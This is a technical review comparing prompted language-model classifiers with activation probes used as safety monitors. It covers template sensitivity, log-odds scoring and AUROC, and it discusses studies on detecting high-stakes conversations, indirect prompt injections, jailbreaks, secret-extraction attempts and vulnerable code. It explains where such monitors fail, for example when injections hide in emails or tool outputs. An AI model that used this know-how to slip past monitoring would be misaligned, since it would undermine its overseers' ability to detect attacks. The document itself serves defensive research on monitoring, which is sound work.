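Here π is the probability of the answer, and the gradient measures how strongly log π responds to small changes in the hidden state. The difference can be small even when the bound is large, because the hidden state can move a long way in directions that hardly affect π. Liu and Chu therefore also forced the two hidden states to be equal at a chosen layer. This consistently reduced the sensitivity, which is better evidence that the distance between the states matters.

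They also calculated how much of the variation in the logits came from the template and how much from the question. The template accounted for more in all but two of the older models. This is a result about averages: c_t varied more than u(x). It isn't evidence against prompted classifiers, because c_t has no effect on AUROC. A template may also raise the logits of "high" and "low" by the same amount, which leaves the log-odds score unchanged. The variation that matters for AUROC is the part that neither the template nor the question explains by itself.

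Sclar and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise from a prompt's final hidden state which of ten formats the prompt used, and it was right at least 98% of the time on all 31 tasks they analysed. Each format must therefore affect the hidden states of different texts in a recognisably similar way. If a format shifted the hidden states of all texts equally, it would add a constant to their scores. That would fit Zhao's finding that the biases are mostly simple shifts, and the finding by Bauer and colleagues that a question's phrasing affected AUROC much less than accuracy.

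### The choice of label words

Li, Zhao and Scarton (2024), in *Label Set Optimization via Activation Distribution Kurtosis for Zero-Shot Classification*, kept the template fixed and changed only the label words. The task was to classify a text's stance towards a claim, using label pairs such as "agree" and "disagree" or "pro" and "con". They tested three models on nine datasets and measured performance by macro-F1. This metric scores each class by combining the share of its members the model finds with the share of the model's predictions of that class that are correct, then averages the scores across classes.

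On one two-class dataset, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.376 with the worst pair of label words, 0.809 with the dataset's original pair, and 0.909 with the best. The gap between the best and worst label words was above 0.1 for every model and dataset, and above 0.2 for more than half the datasets. The models answered with one of the offered words more than 95% of the time, so unreadable answers can't explain gaps this large. Expanding a single label word into a phrase, such as "agree with the claim", made little difference on average.

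These results show that label words affect the predictions, but not how much they affect AUROC. On a balanced two-class dataset, a classifier that always gives the same answer has a macro-F1 of 0.33, and 0.376 is close to that. Li and colleagues also saw models favor one label. With one set of label words, Google's Flan-T5 tended to answer "support" every time. A constant shift in the scores could produce much of this pattern, and the model might still rank the examples well.

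The high-chair example also assumes that a label word in the text pulls the score towards itself. Zhao and colleagues found indirect evidence for this. When they showed GPT-3 four solved examples and then asked it for facts, 50.2% of its answers repeated one of the four example answers, although only 24.7% should have. The evidence is indirect because worked examples stay the same for every text, so their pull can act as a constant. A label word in the text being classified appears only in some texts, so any pull it has would be an interaction. The size of that pull in current models is conjecture. A developer can test for it by taking texts that contain a label word and comparing their scores under two different pairs of label words.

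### Probability that goes to other answers

Label words also compete with other ways of giving the same answer. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Surface Form Competition* that "computer" and "PC" can both be right, but a multiple-choice test may offer only "computer". Any probability the model gives to "PC" then reduces what is left for "computer", which may score lower than a wrong option as a result.

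*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that this competition can't change the prediction if the probability on all other strings is smaller than the gap between the top two options. For the blood-thinner message, "high" had a probability of 0.60 and "low" had 0.15, which leaves 0.25 for everything else. The gap is 0.45, so "high" would remain the prediction however the remaining 0.25 were divided.

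Under that condition, the missing probability can't change the prediction, but it can change the ranking. The actual score, which ignores synonyms, is 1.39. If the whole 0.25 belonged to synonyms of "high", counting them would raise the score to log(0.85/0.15), or 1.73. If it all belonged to synonyms of "low", counting them would lower the score to log(0.60/0.40), or 0.41. A low-stakes message with a score of 1.0 could therefore rank above or below the blood-thinner message, depending on which label's synonyms hold the missing probability.

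If synonyms take the same share of each answer's probability in every text, they only add a constant. If the share depends on the text, they create an interaction, for example when the model gives more probability to "severe" than to "high" in medical conversations. Holtzman and colleagues corrected for competition by reweighting each option by how likely it is in the context of the task, without the particular question. With two fixed label words, that correction is a constant and can't change AUROC. Adding up the probabilities of several synonyms for each answer could raise or lower it.

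Competition necessarily takes probability away from label words, since probabilities sum to 1. It is less certain that competition lowers the AUROC of monitoring baselines. As the title of the 2023 paper indicates, giving the offered answers more probability does not always improve accuracy.

### The question before or after the text

Llama, Gemma and most other chatbot models process a prompt from left to right. As Liu and Chu explain, a causal mask prevents each position from using anything to its right. If the question comes before the message, the hidden states for the message can depend on the question. In "My blood sugar is low", for example, the hidden state for "low" can already depend on the fact that the task is to judge the stakes. If the question comes after the message, the hidden states for the message are the same whatever the question is, and only later positions can select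 the information relevant to it. In both cases, the final position, where the model gives its answer, can use the whole prompt.

This follows from the model's design, but the design doesn't determine which order works better. Putting the question first could help the model pick out relevant details, while putting it last keeps the instruction close to the answer. That closeness should matter more for long messages, because they put more text between an early question and the answer. If so, moving the question would change the scores of long and short messages by different amounts, which is an interaction between question position and message length.

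Some evidence suggests that small models depend more on what comes last in the template. In McKenzie's study, the template with the question at the end was the best only for Gemma-3-1B, but it also differed from the others in wording. Liu and Chu replaced single words in either half of a template. In the Qwen1.5 and Llama-3.2 series, changes to the second half moved the hidden state more in the smaller models, and changes to the first half moved it more in the larger ones. They did not find this pattern in the older GPT-2 and Pythia models, and moving the hidden state more need not make the ranking worse. Position could plausibly affect AUROC, but these experiments don't isolate its effect.

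### Answering the message instead of classifying it

Chatbots are trained to respond to messages, so a template sometimes fails to make the model classify a message instead. For example, a model prompted to classify the stakes of "Is the tide high or low at noon?" as high or low might assign probabilities to "high" and "low" as answers about the tide. The log-odds score would then not measure the stakes. A template might prevent this by clearly marking where the message begins and ends, or by putting the classification question after the message.

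Refusals raise a similar problem. McKenzie's team worked around them by comparing the likelihoods of fixed answers, which gives every text a score but not necessarily a good one. If a refusal takes probability from "high" and "low" in equal proportion, the log-odds score stays the same. For example, a message's probabilities might fall from 0.60 and 0.15 to 0.06 and 0.015, and its score would still be 1.39. If the refusal takes proportionally more from one answer, the score changes. Models refuse only some texts, so this change would vary by text, making it an interaction.

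The damage from refusals is easier to predict with written answers. If a developer counts a refusal as "not flagged" and models refuse harmful requests more often than harmless ones, the true positive rate falls. Counting every refusal as "flagged" could raise it, making the model look good at recognising high-stakes messages when it is only reluctant to discuss certain subjects. The refusals are documented, but how much they change a log-odds ranking, and how much a better template would help, is still conjecture.

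### Measurements from 2026

*The Unsampled Truth* (Schwager, Hau and colleagues, 2026) varied four parts of a prompt at the same time. The researchers tested 13 open models with up to 14 billion parameters, including Qwen3 and Gemma-4, on personality questionnaires. Each model answered as one of five fictional people. For each person, the researchers used five wordings of the description, five of the instruction, five of the questionnaire item, and five sets of answer symbols, such as 1 to 5 or A to E. They read the answers from the probabilities of the symbols, much as a prompted classifier does.

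On one of the two questionnaires, answers to two equivalent prompts differed by an average of half a step to a full step on a five-point scale. In most models, changing the instruction or the symbols moved the answers more than rewording the item or the description did. This suggests that a developer with time for only a few templates should vary the instruction and the form of the answer before trying synonyms.

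Schwager's team also found that much of the variation came from combinations of prompt parts rather than single parts. The fictional person in their experiment corresponds to the text in classification, since it is the only part that should change the answers. A combination of person and instruction would therefore correspond to e_t(x). But their analysis pools all combinations, including those between the instruction and the symbols, so it doesn't give the size of the term that matters for AUROC. They also warn that a model whose answers barely change is not necessarily robust. The smallest Llama hardly responded to some changes because it was failing to process the part of the prompt that had changed.

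In *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026) used written answers instead of probabilities. They tested Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen models on three sets of factual questions and three about opinions or values. For each type of change, they calculated consistency, the share of prompt variants that produced the most common answer to a question.

| Type of change | Factual questions | Opinion questions | All questions |
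|---|---|---|---|
| Order of the options | 0.485 | 0.328 | 0.407 |
| Answer labels, such as letters or numbers | 0.827 | 0.771 | 0.799 |
| Format | 0.873 | 0.743 | 0.808 |
| Paraphrase | 0.938 | 0.888 | 0.913 |
| Near-synonyms | 0.938 | 0.933 | 0.936 |

The low figures for the order of the options may be misleading. Kamal and colleagues explain how they matched substituted labels to the original options, but are less clear about shuffled options. If they compared letters without undoing the shuffle, a model that always chose the same option would count as inconsistent. In the other rows, as in Schwager's results, the form of the answer mattered more than the choice of words.

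Models were also less consistent on opinion questions, averaging 0.787 against 0.849 on factual ones. Deciding whether a conversation is "high-stakes" without a definition resembles an opinion question because no outside fact settles the borderline cases. But consistency, like accuracy, is limited as a measure because adding a constant to every score can change the answers for texts near the threshold without changing how the texts are ranked.

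### The objection that the scoring method is to blame

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported prompt sensitivity comes from how researchers score the answers. A program that looks for an exact phrase will mark a correct answer wrong if the model words it differently. Comparing the probabilities of fixed options can also miss a correct answer that the model would have given in another form. A template that changes the form of the answers can therefore change the measured accuracy even if just as many answers are correct.

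They tested seven models: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2-7B, Gemma-2-9B, Ministral-8B, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Three of their six benchmarks were multiple-choice (ARC-Challenge, OpenbookQA and GPQA Diamond), and three required free-form answers (NarrativeQA, MATH and SimpleQA). They used GPT-4o to paraphrase the original prompts into 12 templates, which the three multiple-choice benchmarks shared. They scored most benchmarks in two ways. The first was a conventional method, which for multiple-choice questions meant comparing the log-likelihoods of the options. The second used Gemini 2.0 Flash to judge whether the model's written answer matched the correct one.

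On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across the templates under log-likelihood scoring, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With Gemini as the judge, the standard deviation was 0.005. (Hua and colleagues also report a range of 0.17 with the judge, but 12 accuracies with that range would have a standard deviation of at least 0.03. A range of 0.017 would fit.)

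The ranking of models also became more stable. The table gives the average rank correlation between pairs of templates, which is 1 if the models rank in the same order under every template and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. Both columns use the same four open models.

| Benchmark | Log-likelihood scoring | Model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
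| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |

On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the ranking of the four models still depended heavily on the template. On MATH, the conventional method was a program that recognised equivalent mathematical expressions, and it gave 0.96 over all seven models, the same as the judge. A well-designed program can therefore be as stable as a language model judge.

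Part of the instability under log-likelihood scoring may come from scoring the wrong answer tokens. Four of the 12 multiple-choice templates number the options, while the others use letters, and Hua and colleagues don't state which tokens they scored for each. If they scored letters throughout, accuracy under the four numbered templates would fall to about chance, which is 0.25 and matches Gemma-2's lowest result. With the other eight templates at 0.90, the standard deviation would be about 0.31, close to the reported 0.28. This is only a guess, but if it is right, the large standard deviation reflects a mismatch between template and scoring that a careful researcher would notice.

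The scoring method clearly accounts for some of the sensitivity to templates. Sclar and colleagues found that 24% of single format changes moved accuracy by at least five points when the model's written answer had to match the correct one, but only 11% did when they ranked the valid answers by probability. The scoring method can't account for all of the sensitivity, because Li's models almost always answered with an offered label word and their performance still varied widely with the choice of words.

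Hua's check with human annotators also shows that individual answers can change while accuracy stays stable. For each benchmark, people marked one model's answers to 50 questions under all 12 templates. Across the six benchmarks, 27% of the questions got a correct answer under some templates and a wrong one under others. On ARC-Challenge, the figure was 14%, even though Gemma-2's overall accuracy hardly changed. Each template must have gained about as many correct answers as it lost. Similarly, a template could reorder many pairs of texts and leave AUROC almost unchanged.

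The objection applies directly to the prompted baselines in probe studies, because a log-odds score compares the likelihoods of fixed answers. The model may classify a conversation equally well under every template, and the template may only affect how well the likelihoods of the two label words reflect that classification. AUROC removes the effect of a general bias towards one label word, but not effects that vary from text to text. Even if those effects come entirely from the scoring method, they change the baseline AUROC that researchers compare with the probe's.

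Switching to written answers requires the model to generate an answer and a second model to judge it, and the result is a yes or no rather than a graded score. A researcher who has both the written answers and the log-odds scores can check whether they agree on the development split. If the written answers are stable across templates but the log-odds scores are not, it is better to change the label words or the point at which the score is read, and there is less reason to doubt the model's judgement.

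## Prompt-injection and code-security detection: judging by yes-or-no answers

A study that records only a model's written verdicts can't easily distinguish two effects of a template. A *threshold shift* makes the model more or less likely to answer "unsafe" without changing how it ranks the inputs. A *ranking change* alters which negative examples some positive example ranks above or below. Two studies from 2026 report that probes outperform written verdicts by a large margin, which could reflect either effect.

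### Four prompts for one judge

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that a model will read, such as an email it has to summarise. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Max Fomin compared several detectors of this and other attacks. One was Llama-3.1-8B used as a judge, which wrote SAFE or UNSAFE for each input.

Fomin tried four prompts on 10,054 inputs from three datasets of indirect injections and three benign datasets. One is a zero-shot prompt for a verdict, without examples; one names indirect injection; one includes three solved examples; and one casts the model as a security analyst. Fomin dropped a fifth prompt, for step-by-step reasoning, because the model's output ended before it reached a verdict. The last three columns below are calculated from the two rates.

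| Prompt | TPR | FPR | Yes-or-no AUROC | Sensitivity d′ | Criterion c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 11.0% | 1.4% | 0.55 | 0.97 | 1.71 |
| Names indirect injection | 23.5% | 0.5% | 0.62 | 1.85 | 1.65 |
| Three solved examples | 46.0% | 3.5% | 0.71 | 1.71 | 0.96 |
| Security analyst | 93.0% | 18.9% | 0.87 | 2.36 | −0.30 |

The zero-shot prompt's yes-or-no AUROC is barely better than guessing and the analyst prompt's is good, but a single ranking with two thresholds could produce both results. One way to check is to see whether both points fit on one concave ROC curve, which never gets steeper from left to right. Scores produce such a curve when inputs with higher scores are always more likely to be attacks.

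The slope is 0.110 / 0.014 = 7.9 from the origin to the zero-shot point, 0.820 / 0.175 = 4.7 from there to the analyst point, and 0.070 / 0.811 = 0.09 from there to the top right corner. Because the slopes fall, a concave curve can pass through both points, and any such curve has an area of at least 0.87 under it. If the prompts do share a curve, their log-odds scores have the same AUROC, and the zero-shot prompt's 0.55 is low only because its threshold is strict.

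However, a threshold shift can't explain all four results. The prompt that names indirect injection catches more than twice as many attacks as the zero-shot prompt, with fewer false alarms. Loosening a threshold never lowers the false positive rate, so the two prompts must rank the inputs differently, unless the difference is due to chance, which is unlikely with this many inputs. The results for the other three prompts could all lie on one concave ROC curve with an area of at least 0.90 under it. Naming the attack may therefore have improved the ranking, while the examples and the analyst role may have only loosened the threshold.

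Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study human judgements, offers another way to separate the two effects. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, apply it to language models that must decide whether to act. Their formulas are

d′ = z(TPR) − z(FPR), c = −½ [z(TPR) + z(FPR)],

where z(p) is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. The sensitivity d′ measures how far apart the scores of the two classes are, and the criterion c measures how reluctant the model is to say yes. On one benchmark, Dong and colleagues found two models with balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64, although one rarely called a tool and the other called it on most examples. Balanced accuracy is the same number as yes-or-no AUROC, so equal values can also hide very different thresholds.

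For Fomin's prompts, d′ rises from 0.97 to 2.36 between the extremes, while c falls from 1.71 to −0.30. By these measures, the analyst prompt both ranks inputs better and flags them more readily. But the formulas assume that the scores of both classes are normally distributed with the same spread. If the scores of harmless inputs vary about twice as much as those of attacks, one pair of normal distributions fits both extremes, and the ranking may not have changed. We can't check the assumption with only one pair of true-positive and false-positive rates per prompt.

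The analyst prompt's false alarms give a reason to doubt its ranking. The prompt flagged 40.6% of the ordinary instructions in the OpenOrca dataset and 91.1% of the harmless emails in BIPIA, one of the injection datasets. Its 93.0% true positive rate is an average over three datasets, and Fomin doesn't give a separate figure for BIPIA's emails. If the rate for those emails was similar, the prompt hardly distinguished malicious emails from harmless ones, and its score of 0.87 partly reflects an ability to tell emails from other text.

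### What the log-odds would have added

Fomin notes that the judge "cannot be smoothly thresholded", because each prompt gives a single operating point. This limit comes from using only the judge's written answer. Because Llama-3.1-8B is an open model, Fomin could have used the log-odds of UNSAFE against SAFE to plot a full ROC curve for every prompt. If a model returns only text, a developer can ask it for a confidence rating. Each confidence level then acts as a threshold and adds a point to the curve (*LLMs as Signal Detectors*, 2026).

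Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) show in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* that a model's written answers can leave out information that its log-odds contain. They gave Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, 1,200 logical conclusions, half of them valid, and asked whether each followed from its premises. The model answered YES every time, so its yes-or-no AUROC was 0.50. The log-odds of those same answers had an AUROC of 0.887, and a probe reached 0.964. The probe's lead was therefore 0.46 over the written answers but only 0.08 over the log-odds.

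Using a single threshold fitted on other logical structures raised the model's accuracy from 50% to 81%. Villuri and colleagues also varied the phrasing, the answer words and the order of the options across five models. In the 90 configurations with meaningful answer words, accuracy closely followed the position of the threshold, while the ranking changed far less. They tested only logic problems and models with at most 8 billion parameters. Their results make it plausible that Fomin's prompts caused a large threshold shift, but confirming this would require the log-odds from those prompts.

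### Comparing at the same false positive rate

Fomin compared the probe and the judge at nearly equal false positive rates: 3.4% for the probe at its default threshold and 3.5% for the judge when its prompt included solved examples. The probe caught 68.2% of the indirect injections, and the judge caught 46.0%.

For the full benchmark of about 105,000 inputs, Fomin used the zero-shot judge, which had a false positive rate of 4.4%. Fomin then set the probe's threshold so that it flagged the same share of the purely benign datasets. These are the detection rates at that threshold:

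| Type of attack | Zero-shot judge | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 85.8% | 67.0% |
| Jailbreaks | 60.0% | 62.7% |
| Indirect injections | 7.1% | 64.9% |
| Injections through an agent's tools | 21.5% | 94.5% |
| Attempts to extract a secret | 31.8% | 63.4% |

The judge does much better than the probe on plainly harmful requests, and the two are close on jailbreaks, which try to persuade a model to ignore its safety rules. The probe's largest leads are on attacks hidden in other material. On indirect injections, it leads by 58 percentage points against the zero-shot prompt but by only 22 against the prompt with solved examples. More than half of the lead seems to depend on the choice of the zero-shot prompt, though the two comparisons use different samples and so aren't strictly comparable.

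Matching the false positive rate in this way changes only the probe's threshold. The judge's rate is still set by its prompt, which leaves the analyst prompt out of the comparison. Fomin calls that prompt non-viable because of its false alarms, and this is true when it is used to produce written verdicts. With log-odds, a developer could have applied a stricter threshold to the same prompt. If the prompt's ROC curve is concave and passes through its one known point, its true positive rate at a 3.5% false positive rate could be anywhere from 17% to 92%. The probe's 68% is within that range, so we can't tell from the verdicts which method would have performed better.

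Gulati and Wunder's *Auditing the Judge* (2026) makes the fuller comparison on a different task, detecting wrong answers to mathematical problems. It calls a written yes or no a "one-bit degradation" of the judge's score, and compares a probe with the judge's probability of YES, rescaled against NO. When a reviewer could check only 5% of the answers, the probe's ranking found between 1.3 and 22.5 percentage points more of the errors than the judge's, across six combinations of model and dataset. In one of the six, the AUROCs showed no clear difference, but the probe still found 9.3 points more. Probes can therefore outperform graded scores, at least with the judge prompt used in that study, and the difference may appear only at the review rate a developer plans to use.

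### Datasets the probe has not seen

Fomin's main finding is that the usual way of testing such probes overstates their performance. In ordinary cross-validation, where training and test examples come from the same datasets, the probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996. Fomin then used *leave-one-dataset-out* evaluation, which trains on every dataset except one, tests on the one left out, and repeats this for each dataset. The AUROC over all the held-out predictions was 0.912. For probes on three other models, the AUROC dropped by between 0.080 and 0.165.

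A likely reason for the drop is that 11 of the 17 datasets are entirely malicious or entirely benign, so a probe can do well by recognising which dataset a text came from. A separate classifier identified the source dataset from the same activations 89.1% of the time. Fomin doesn't claim that such shortcuts cause the whole drop, because removing the shortcuts identified in a related probe barely changed that probe's performance. The matched comparison with the judge uses held-out predictions, so the probe's lead there doesn't come from having trained on the same datasets.

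Choosing a template on development data from the same source as the test data could cause a milder form of this problem. Suppose every malicious development example is an email and every benign one is an ordinary instruction. A template that leads the model to flag all emails would score best on the development split, do well on a test split from the same source, and then wrongly flag most of a real inbox. The analyst prompt's false alarms on harmless emails suggest that this danger is real. But choosing one of four templates leaves much less room to fit a dataset's quirks than training 4,096 weights does, so the drop should be smaller. Fomin did not test this. One could test it directly by choosing the template with one dataset left out and then scoring it on that dataset.

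Probes also have settings that can matter as much as wording. On a set of email attacks called LLMail, Fomin's probe was 71.4% accurate when it read the last token of the user's message. When it read the last token of the whole prompt, four tokens later, accuracy fell to 29.1%.

### Vulnerable functions and their fixes

In *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses*, Wiryadi (2026) trained probes on vulnerable Python functions paired with their repaired versions. On 152 held-out samples with the same four types of flaw, the probes on five open models had accuracies of 0.72 to 0.77. When the same models answered yes or no, their accuracies were 0.49 to 0.52.

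We can't tell from those accuracies whether the prompted models ranked the functions badly. A model that gives the same answer for a function and its fixed version is right about exactly one of them, so its accuracy over complete pairs is 0.50 no matter how well its log-odds separate the two. Wiryadi reports no AUROC for the prompted models on this test and doesn't specify which prompt produced the accuracies.

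Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, show how misleading scores based on yes-or-no answers can be. They tested seven models on 1,000 pairs of C and C++ functions. GPT-5.2 had the highest F1 score (calculated for one class, not averaged across classes like macro-F1), but its 0.67 was no better than a detector would get by flagging every function. It flagged both functions in 82% of the pairs and judged both correctly in only 11%.

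Wiryadi's second experiment does measure ranking separately from the choice of threshold. It used 147 publicly disclosed vulnerabilities, each fixed by changing one function, whose flaw types were absent from the probe's training data. It measured the win-rate, which is the share of pairs in which the vulnerable function scores higher than its fixed version. Chance is 50%, and adding the same constant to both scores in a pair doesn't change the result.

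Wiryadi asked the prompted models, as security reviewers, whether each function contained a vulnerability, using three prompts: one without examples, one with a few solved examples and one requesting chain-of-thought reasoning. The written verdict was the same for both functions in 72% to 97% of pairs, depending on the model and prompt, so Wiryadi also read the log-odds, which almost never tied. The last three rows give the win-rates based on the log-odds.

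| Method | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | DeepSeek-Coder 33B | Devstral-Small | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 61.2% | 66.2% | 60.8% | 66.9% | 63.4% |
| Prompt without examples | 43.8% | 49.0% | 33.6% | 48.6% | 50.3% |
| Prompt with solved examples | 44.5% | 56.5% | 35.4% | 45.6% | 49.3% |
| Chain-of-thought prompt | 57.8% | 55.5% | 44.7% | 53.1% | 56.2% |

The probe beats every prompt on every model, and a threshold shift can't explain this. But its lead over each model's best prompt is modest, at 3 to 16 percentage points, and is statistically significant only for DeepSeek-Coder. Wiryadi picked the best prompt on the same pairs used for the comparison, and acknowledges that this favours the prompted models.

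DeepSeek-Coder's win-rate of 33.6% is too far below chance for the model to have had no information. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, found similar reversals when language models judged whether German texts were AI-written, and points out that a bias towards one answer can't produce them. The scores must rank the examples in reverse. This may happen because a repaired function often contains a visible safety check, which draws the model's attention to the danger. Reversing DeepSeek-Coder's scores would give a win-rate of about 66%, higher than the probe's 60.8%, but a developer would need labelled development pairs to justify doing so. The model also failed to give a verdict in 16% of cases under this prompt, so its win-rate covers fewer pairs.

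Wiryadi searched more widely for a good probe than for a good prompt. For each layer tried, the search covered four ways of combining tokens and three strengths of regularisation, a penalty that keeps the weights small. Wiryadi chose among these by cross-validation on the training data, keeping all the code from one project together, so there was no test leakage. The three prompts differed in their examples and reasoning but asked the same basic question. An equally wide search would also have tried other questions, label words and layouts. The experiment shows that a trained probe can find a signal that three prompts failed to bring out. The paper's title makes the broader claim that the model's output "misses" the signal.

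More examples might not have helped. In *From Lab to Reality* (2025), which also tested models on vulnerable and repaired functions, adding solved examples improved all three reported metrics for one model and made the other three models worse.

Cichoń and Dmitruk provide the strongest evidence that prompted classifiers still trail probes on code when scored by log-odds. They tested six open models on their 1,000 pairs by within-pair ranking. The written verdicts scored 0.50 to 0.57, the log-odds 0.45 to 0.55 and the probes 0.81 to 0.82. Length explains little of the probe's lead, because the probe still scored 0.78 on pairs of equal length. A simple classifier based on the words in the code scored 0.64 on those pairs. They trained the probe on labelled pairs from other projects in the same collection, whereas the log-odds came from a single question, whether the function contains a security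 vulnerability.

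## OpenAI's monitoring study: one template, and probes that depend on prompts

The code-security probes came from a wider search than the three prompts they beat. Two OpenAI researchers, Tillman and Mossing (2025), made a similarly uneven comparison in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, where the prompted baseline used one plain question per task. Their probes overtook this baseline once they had enough labelled data. The probes also did better when they read the activations after a question about the text, so the question's wording can change a probe's score too.

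### Four tasks and one plain question

Both methods used the same model, an earlier version of ChatGPT-4o. The researchers held out about a fifth of each dataset for testing.

| Task | Texts | Positives in test set | Negatives in test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | passages labelled by experts for OpenAI's moderation categories | 149 | 373 |
| Violence | the same passages | 222 | 300 |
| Hallucination | the model's own answers to factual questions from SimpleQA | 1,013 | 1,017 |
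| Sentiment | film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes | 871 | 835 |

The moderation test sets are small. For a method with an AUROC of 0.90, the standard error is about 0.018 on harassment and 0.007 on hallucination, by a common approximation. An AUROC lead of 0.02 on harassment could easily be due to chance.

For violence, the template asks the model whether the passage contains violence and tells it to answer "Yes" or "No". The passage comes next, followed by a short repeat of the question. The score is the logit of "Yes" minus the logit of "No", which equals the log-odds score. Unlike with Fomin's written verdicts, a badly placed threshold can't lower this baseline's AUROC.

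The template names the category but doesn't define it. In one of the study's examples, a user asks for a story in which one Harry Potter character stabs another, and the assistant refuses. Someone could reasonably say that this passage contains violence, because of the request, or that it doesn't, because there is no story. A probe can learn from labelled passages which reading the experts preferred, but the template doesn't give the prompted model that information.

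### What the labelled examples added

Tillman and Mossing plotted each probe's AUROC against the number of positive examples in its training data. The prompted model was a strong baseline when labels were scarce, but even an ordinary last-token probe could outperform it with enough labels.

The probes' lead was clearest on hallucination, but part of it may come from how the data was selected. The researchers sampled five answers to each question and kept only questions where all five were right or all five were wrong. Every answer to a given question therefore has the same label, so a probe could do well by detecting the kinds of question the model gets wrong, without using any information from the answer. The training and test data have no questions in common, but they can contain the same kinds of question. Training a probe on the questions alone would show how much of the lead this explains.

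The lead on moderation may come more from the labels than from the activations. Tillman and Mossing report anecdotally that a much smaller model fine-tuned for moderation matched or slightly beat their best methods. That model was trained on a larger, different dataset and used the text, not ChatGPT-4o's activations.

Tillman and Mossing also put between 1 and 32 random labelled examples into the prompt, repeating the template for each one with the correct answer filled in. The examples didn't help, and on the moderation tasks performance tended to fall as their number grew. Since a constant shift towards one answer can't lower AUROC, the examples must have changed how the model ranked the passages. Tillman and Mossing suggest that prompt length may be the cause, since a moderation passage often runs to hundreds of tokens. They add that a different dataset or better prompt engineering might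 change the result.

The researchers call their estimates of zero-shot performance "likely pessimistic". They put little effort into the prompts, and they expect that more effort could matter a lot when a task is subtle or the labels follow a complicated rubric. They also didn't use a reasoning model or let the model write out its reasoning before answering. The study shows that probes trained on enough labels can beat a plain question, but not how those probes would compare with a carefully written one.

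The researchers tuned the probes more than the baseline. They varied the layer and regularisation strength, and settled on a layer three-quarters of the way through the model. They describe a training split and a test split but no development split, and they don't say which data guided these choices. If they used the test data, leakage helped the probes but not the baseline. The benefit was probably small, because they used the same layer for every task.

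### Whether both methods had the same template

Tillman and Mossing wrote two versions of the template. The prefix-and-suffix version puts the question before and after the passage, and the suffix-only version puts it only after. They say that the baseline used prefix-and-suffix and that the probes used the same template. This conflicts with their statement, after comparing the two versions on probes, that all their experiments show results from suffix-only prompting.

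If the baseline had the question before and after the passage and the probes had it only after, the mismatch probably favoured the baseline. Adding the prefix slightly improved the probes. It may also have improved the prompted model, in which case the probes' true lead is larger than reported. But the researchers don't report how the prefix affected the baseline, and it could have made its ranking worse. The comparison with ordinary probes depends less on this, because those probes read the passage without a question.

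OpenAI's researchers had a practical reason to prefer the suffix-only version. When a developer monitors for several categories, the model can process the passage once and then run a short suffix for each category. With a prefix, it has to process the passage again for each category, because the text before the passage changes.

### The disagreement with the high-stakes study

McKenzie and colleagues found that their probe on Llama-3.3-70B needed examples from the target setting to beat the prompted model. They give two reasons why probes look better in the OpenAI study. First, they trained on synthetic texts and tested on real conversations, whereas Tillman and Mossing mostly trained and tested on real data from the same source. Second, they optimised their prompts more than Tillman and Mossing did.

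In both studies, probes overtook the prompted model after training on labelled data similar to the test data. McKenzie's team didn't change the baseline's template in that experiment, so changing the training data alone was enough to reverse the ranking. This supports their first explanation, but it doesn't show how much using only one template hurt the OpenAI baseline.

An experiment could separate the two causes by scoring four classifiers on the same model and test set. Let P_same and P_other be the AUROCs of an ordinary probe trained on data from the same source as the test set and from another source. Let B_plain and B_tuned be the AUROCs of the prompted model with one plain template and with the best of several, chosen on development data. The probe's lead is P_same − B_plain under OpenAI's conditions and P_other − B_tuned under McKenzie's. The difference between those leads is

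(P_same − B_plain) − (P_other − B_tuned) = (P_same − P_other) + (B_tuned − B_plain).

The first bracket on the right is the effect of the training data, and the second is the effect of the prompts. The two effects add up exactly because the template doesn't affect an ordinary probe and the probe's training data doesn't affect the prompted model. Suppose the AUROCs are P_same = 0.97, P_other = 0.92, B_plain = 0.90 and B_tuned = 0.93. The probe leads by 0.07 under the first set of conditions and trails by 0.01 under the second. Of the 0.08 difference, 0.05 comes from the training data and 0.03 from the prompts.

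McKenzie's team has measured most of this for high-stakes conversations. Training on 256 target examples raised the probe's average by about 0.06. They would also need to run a plain template on the test data to estimate the effect of the prompts. That effect may be small for Llama-3.3-70B, since templates mattered most for the smaller models. It could be larger for moderation, where the labels follow OpenAI's categories and the plain template leaves out their definitions. The experiment should therefore cover both tasks.

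Probes can still beat prompted models when the data source changes. In a post on the Alignment Forum, Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues introduced nine tasks that involve analysing a model's written reasoning, such as predicting what the model will do next. On data unlike the training data, probes and simple word-frequency classifiers often did better than prompted monitors with or without examples. The researchers chose tasks on which a prompted GPT-5.2 fell short, so the results don't show how often this happens in general.

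### Asking a question before reading the probe

Tillman and Mossing call their combined method *prompted probing*. They append a question to the passage, run the model, and train a probe on the activations at the last token. A prompted baseline uses the same kind of template, but it relies on the model's fixed weights for "Yes" and "No", while the probe learns its own weights from labelled examples, usually at an earlier layer.

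Prompted probes beat ordinary last-token probes, by the widest margin when there were few training examples. Tillman and Mossing also trained moderation probes on English passages and tested them on other languages, and they ran a similar test across single messages and conversations. Prompted probes did as well as ordinary probes or better in these tests. Tillman and Mossing write in their LessWrong summary, *Investigating task specific prompts and sparse autoencoders*, that combining asking and probing improves on either alone. Adding the Yes-minus-No score to the probe as an extra input did not substantially improve results further.

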